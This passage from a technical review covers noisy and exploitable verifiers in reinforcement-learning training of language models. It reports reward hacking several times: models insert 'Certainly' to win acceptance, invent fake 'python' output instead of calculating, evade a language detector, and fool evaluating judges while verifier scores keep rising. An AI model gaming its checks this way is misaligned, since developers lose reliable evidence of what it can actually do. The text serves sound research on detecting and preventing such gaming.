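J is 1 for a perfect verifier, so errors multiply the learning signal by J. If 40% of the answers are good, a perfect verifier gives good answers an advantage of +0.6 and bad ones −0.4. With 10% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the advantages shrink to +0.51 and −0.34. The medical verifier that did poorly on mathematics had a J of 0.225, which would reduce them to +0.135 and −0.09. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

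In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict that a model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. They tested this by randomly flipping verdicts while training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 programming problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Solved after training |
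|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The theory also predicts that a verifier with any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one, only more slowly. Training lasted two passes over the data, which was too short to confirm this.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous. They connect this to a result in their theory, but that result predicts the opposite late in training, when progress is faster without false rejections. Division by the standard deviation explains the difference better. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts 70% of the wrong ones produces widely varying rewards, and dividing by this larger spread weakens the signal. By the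 paper's formula, the signal at the start was more than twice as strong with false rejections as with false acceptances, though groups of only eight answers narrow the gap. Once most answers are right, the advantage reverses. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false acceptances are always worse at the same J.

For a hop filter, J depends on what earns the reward. Suppose a chain is rewarded only if every hop passes, and a flawed chain has one bad hop. If the verifier's errors are independent, then

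J for a chain of n hops = (1 − u)<sup>n−1</sup>(1 − u − f)

With the rates above, J falls from 0.85 for a single hop to 0.73 for four hops and 0.54 for ten. Rewarding each hop separately would avoid this loss. J can also fall as the model improves. At the false acceptance rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, a verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions would have a J of 0.63 on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.12 on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

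### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are random, so every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every right answer is equally likely to be rejected. Real verifiers also make systematic errors, which depend on features of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model trained on the filtered data can learn to produce the features that trigger these errors.

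*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding known faults to a perfect checker of decimal sums. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
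| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3 finished 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers. False acceptances that the models could exploit did much more damage. When the word "Certainly" triggered acceptance, the models added it to calculations that were mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer earned the reward, so right answers no longer had an advantage and progress stopped. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote something that looked like computer code and made up its output instead of doing the calculation, and accuracy collapsed.

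The models rarely wrote "python" at first, so the checker accepted few wrong answers and J was close to 1. As they used the word more, the false acceptance rate rose towards 1 and J fell towards 0. Measuring J only at the start would therefore not have revealed the danger. In another test, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate, but the models ended up worse.

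The outcome is predicted using the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. In tests with about 60 three-token phrases, common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse, and common ones associated with right answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear, because the model got rewards without them. An error also does no harm if the model never produces the trigger. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", and it learned almost normally.

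Models can often learn to avoid systematic false rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 switched to Chinese, while OLMo3 inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic. If the checker had rejected every answer in one subject area, rewording answers would not have helped, and the models would have learned nothing in that area.

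If these results carry over to hop filters, a verifier that confuses homes with birthplaces is more dangerous than one that makes the same number of random mistakes. The model could be rewarded for choosing any place mentioned near a person's name. Whether its performance then plateaued or collapsed would depend partly on how often those choices still led to the right country.

### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

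Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed every verdict in a group of answers to the same question. With 20% of groups reversed, the average result was within one point of the result from training without errors, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The test had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

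Reversing all the verdicts in a group is an unusually mild form of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage, so if it happens with probability p, the average signal is still 1 − 2p times the original, or 60% at p = 20%. The errors are also redrawn each time a question comes up, so no question is permanently mislabeled. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed verdicts on individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell by 3.6 points.

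Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied answer keys that stay wrong throughout training. Earlier work had reported large gains from training on a dataset in which every answer was supposed to be wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the answers were correct. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct answers, and no better than when the reward only checked the format. With 10% wrong answers, the score dropped by 1.5 points, and the drop grew steadily as the share of wrong answers increased.

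The wrong answers came from the same model, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. The model received far more reward than on correct data, explored less, and wrote shorter solutions. Real annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples in a set of database queries, and models trained on the corrected version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher.

A leave-one-out filter can miss this kind of error when the solver shares the builder's mistake. If a similar model trains on the question, it is rewarded for repeating that mistake. No study covered here measured this on multi-hop questions, but the mechanism is the same.

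Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and conclude that most of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of error. Random errors mainly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, even when they are rare at first. Persistent errors that a model cannot trigger erode accuracy gradually or have little effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found an example of the last kind in programming exercises with weak tests. The false acceptances did not increase during training, and accuracy on new problems barely changed, although nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

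Training settings explain some of the remaining differences. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, final accuracy depends on J, so longer training can't fully make up for the verifier's errors.

The evidence also relies heavily on one model family. Of the 58 studies, 46 trained a model, and 44 of those used one from the Qwen family. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, while models from other families gained little. The Qwen model's earlier training data may have included the test problems, since the model could reconstruct over half of them from the first 60% of their text. Some of the reported tolerance to noise may therefore be specific to Qwen models.

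### Evidence on single steps

Most of these experiments used verifiers that check a final answer or a finished program, so their relevance to hop filters is largely inferred. In a setup closer to hop filtering, Nie, Deng and colleagues (*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, 2026) trained small models on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and rewarded individual sentences for being grounded in the documents.

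FaithRL gives every sentence of a chain −1 if the final answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 when a small verifier finds support for it in the context and −1 otherwise. When the verifier finds an unsupported sentence, the model also writes a new continuation from just before that sentence, and it learns from comparing the two versions which continuation did better.

The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets. The first number in each cell is F1 accuracy, and the second is the percentage of answers that the context supports.

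| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9; 66.2 | 38.7; 77.3 | 62.3; 79.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60.2; 81.3 | 63.7; 80.0 | 65.1; 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.3; 90.1 | 69.9; 81.8 | 73.7; 91.5 |

Rewarding only the answer made the reasoning worse in the one case that Nie and colleagues tracked throughout training. R1-Distill gave more supported answers on a set of questions about news articles, but more of its chains contained unsupported sentences. This fits the Helsinki example, since a chain with a false hop still earns the full reward if its answer is right. After training with FaithRL, the share of unsupported sentences in R1-Distill's chains with correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. A different, larger model made these judgments, so the improvement isn't just from satisfying the verifier used in training.

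The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Rewarding correct answers lowered R1-Distill's accuracy by six points, which is odd, and a better-tuned baseline might have reduced FaithRL's lead. Much of the gain also came from rewriting, since accuracy fell from 62.3 to 54.3 without it.

The step rewards created a new loophole, because models could earn +1 for sentences that the documents support but that add nothing (the grounded but idle steps from earlier sections). Nie and colleagues therefore deduct a penalty when a sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and another for repeated phrases. Removing the first penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and removing the second lowered it by 7.6, so literal repetition seems to have been the bigger problem. Neither penalty would apply to a sentence giving the film's release year, which is new and supported but unnecessary.

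Step verifiers for mathematics have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which rewording a model's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model. In another, a model trained with such rewards fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school problems.

### Repeated self-training

In repeated self-training, a model writes chains, a verifier filters them, and the model trains on those that pass. If the same verifier also scores the model after each round, the score can keep rising while the chains get worse.

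Suppose 60% of a model's chains are sound at the start, 38% have ordinary errors, and 2% have an error that the verifier always misses. The verifier accepts 95% of the sound chains and 10% of those with ordinary errors. For simplicity, assume that after each round of training on the accepted chains, the model writes the three kinds in the same proportions as in those chains.

| Round | Actually sound | Contain the missed error | Accepted by the verifier |
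|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 2.0% | 62.8% |
| 1 | 90.8% | 3.2% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 3.7% | 95.1% |
| 20 | 91.5% | 8.5% | 95.4% |
| 50 | 69.8% | 30.2% | 96.5% |

The first few rounds help a lot because they remove the ordinary errors. After that, chains with the error the verifier misses slowly displace sound ones, because the verifier always accepts them but rejects 5% of sound chains. The verifier's score rises throughout. Fifty rounds of filtering and retraining would be unusual, but reinforcement learning often makes hundreds of smaller updates.

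This divergence has appeared in real training. Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with language models that predicted the test results. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the verifier kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the true score reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 achieved with real tests. They did only one run with each verifier.

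The danger is greater when a model grades itself. Some methods reward whichever answer the model gives most often. This can work well on small sets of problems, and in one case it raised accuracy on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. But in a larger run described by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps, even as the reward kept rising. In another run, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

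Measuring progress therefore requires a check other than the filtering verifier, preferably human graders or a program that can check answers exactly. A second language model may not be enough. In one experiment, models trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them.

### Remedies

If a builder knows the verifier's error rates, the simplest correction is to replace each reward r with

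(r − f) / J

If a verifier accepts 10% of bad answers (f) and rejects 5% of good ones (u), the corrected reward is 1.06 for an accepted answer and −0.12 for a rejected one. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. In GRPO, the correction has to come after rewards are compared within the group, because the comparison would otherwise cancel it. The correction makes training less stable when J = 1 − f − u is small, because dividing by J magnifies chance variation.

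The table shows this type of correction and several alternatives. Egashira and colleagues report the two results with a trusted checker, and Gupta and Joshi report the rest.

| Remedy | Tested against | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | right answers rejected for their format | score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
| Correcting for known error rates | errors of real answer checkers | 1.2–2.8 points higher |
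| Sending rejected answers to a second, small verifier | right answers that a rule-based checker missed | 2.6–2.8 points higher, for 6% more time per training step |
| Using a trusted checker at every tenth step | triggers that cause a plateau | delay instead of a plateau |
| Using a trusted checker at every second step | a trigger that causes collapse | no collapse |
| Retraining the verifier on inputs that had fooled it | false acceptances found during training | prevented all eight collapses |

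None of these remedies works against every kind of error. Zhu and Kang found that a correction method failed on their wrong answer keys even when given the true error rates, because those errors depended on the question. Only rechecking the answers helped. With the trusted checker, most models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The retrained verifier still accepted 9–31% of answers containing newly discovered tricks.

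Adding another verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones. A different kind of check may therefore be more useful than another language model. In one experiment on mathematics, a model's most common answer earned a reward only if a program could verify a formal proof of it. This training gave each of the three models tested about the same average score on nine benchmarks as training with the true answers (35.4% against 35.6% for one model).

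Builders can also keep doubtful items instead of deleting them. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, only 25–39% of the answers that a verifier accepted were correct. Weighting answers by its verdicts still improved on simple majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using the same verdicts to discard answers made results worse. A weak verifier can evidently be useful for weighting answers even when it is too inaccurate for filtering them.

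For multi-hop chains, this would mean storing every hop with its verdict. A chain with one bad hop could then supply several good examples and one labelled mistake, much as FaithRL penalises an unsupported sentence but still rewards the others. The labels are essential. Accuracy fell when Kwon and colleagues added flagged questions to SAFE's training data, probably because the verifier learned from them as if their evidence were complete.
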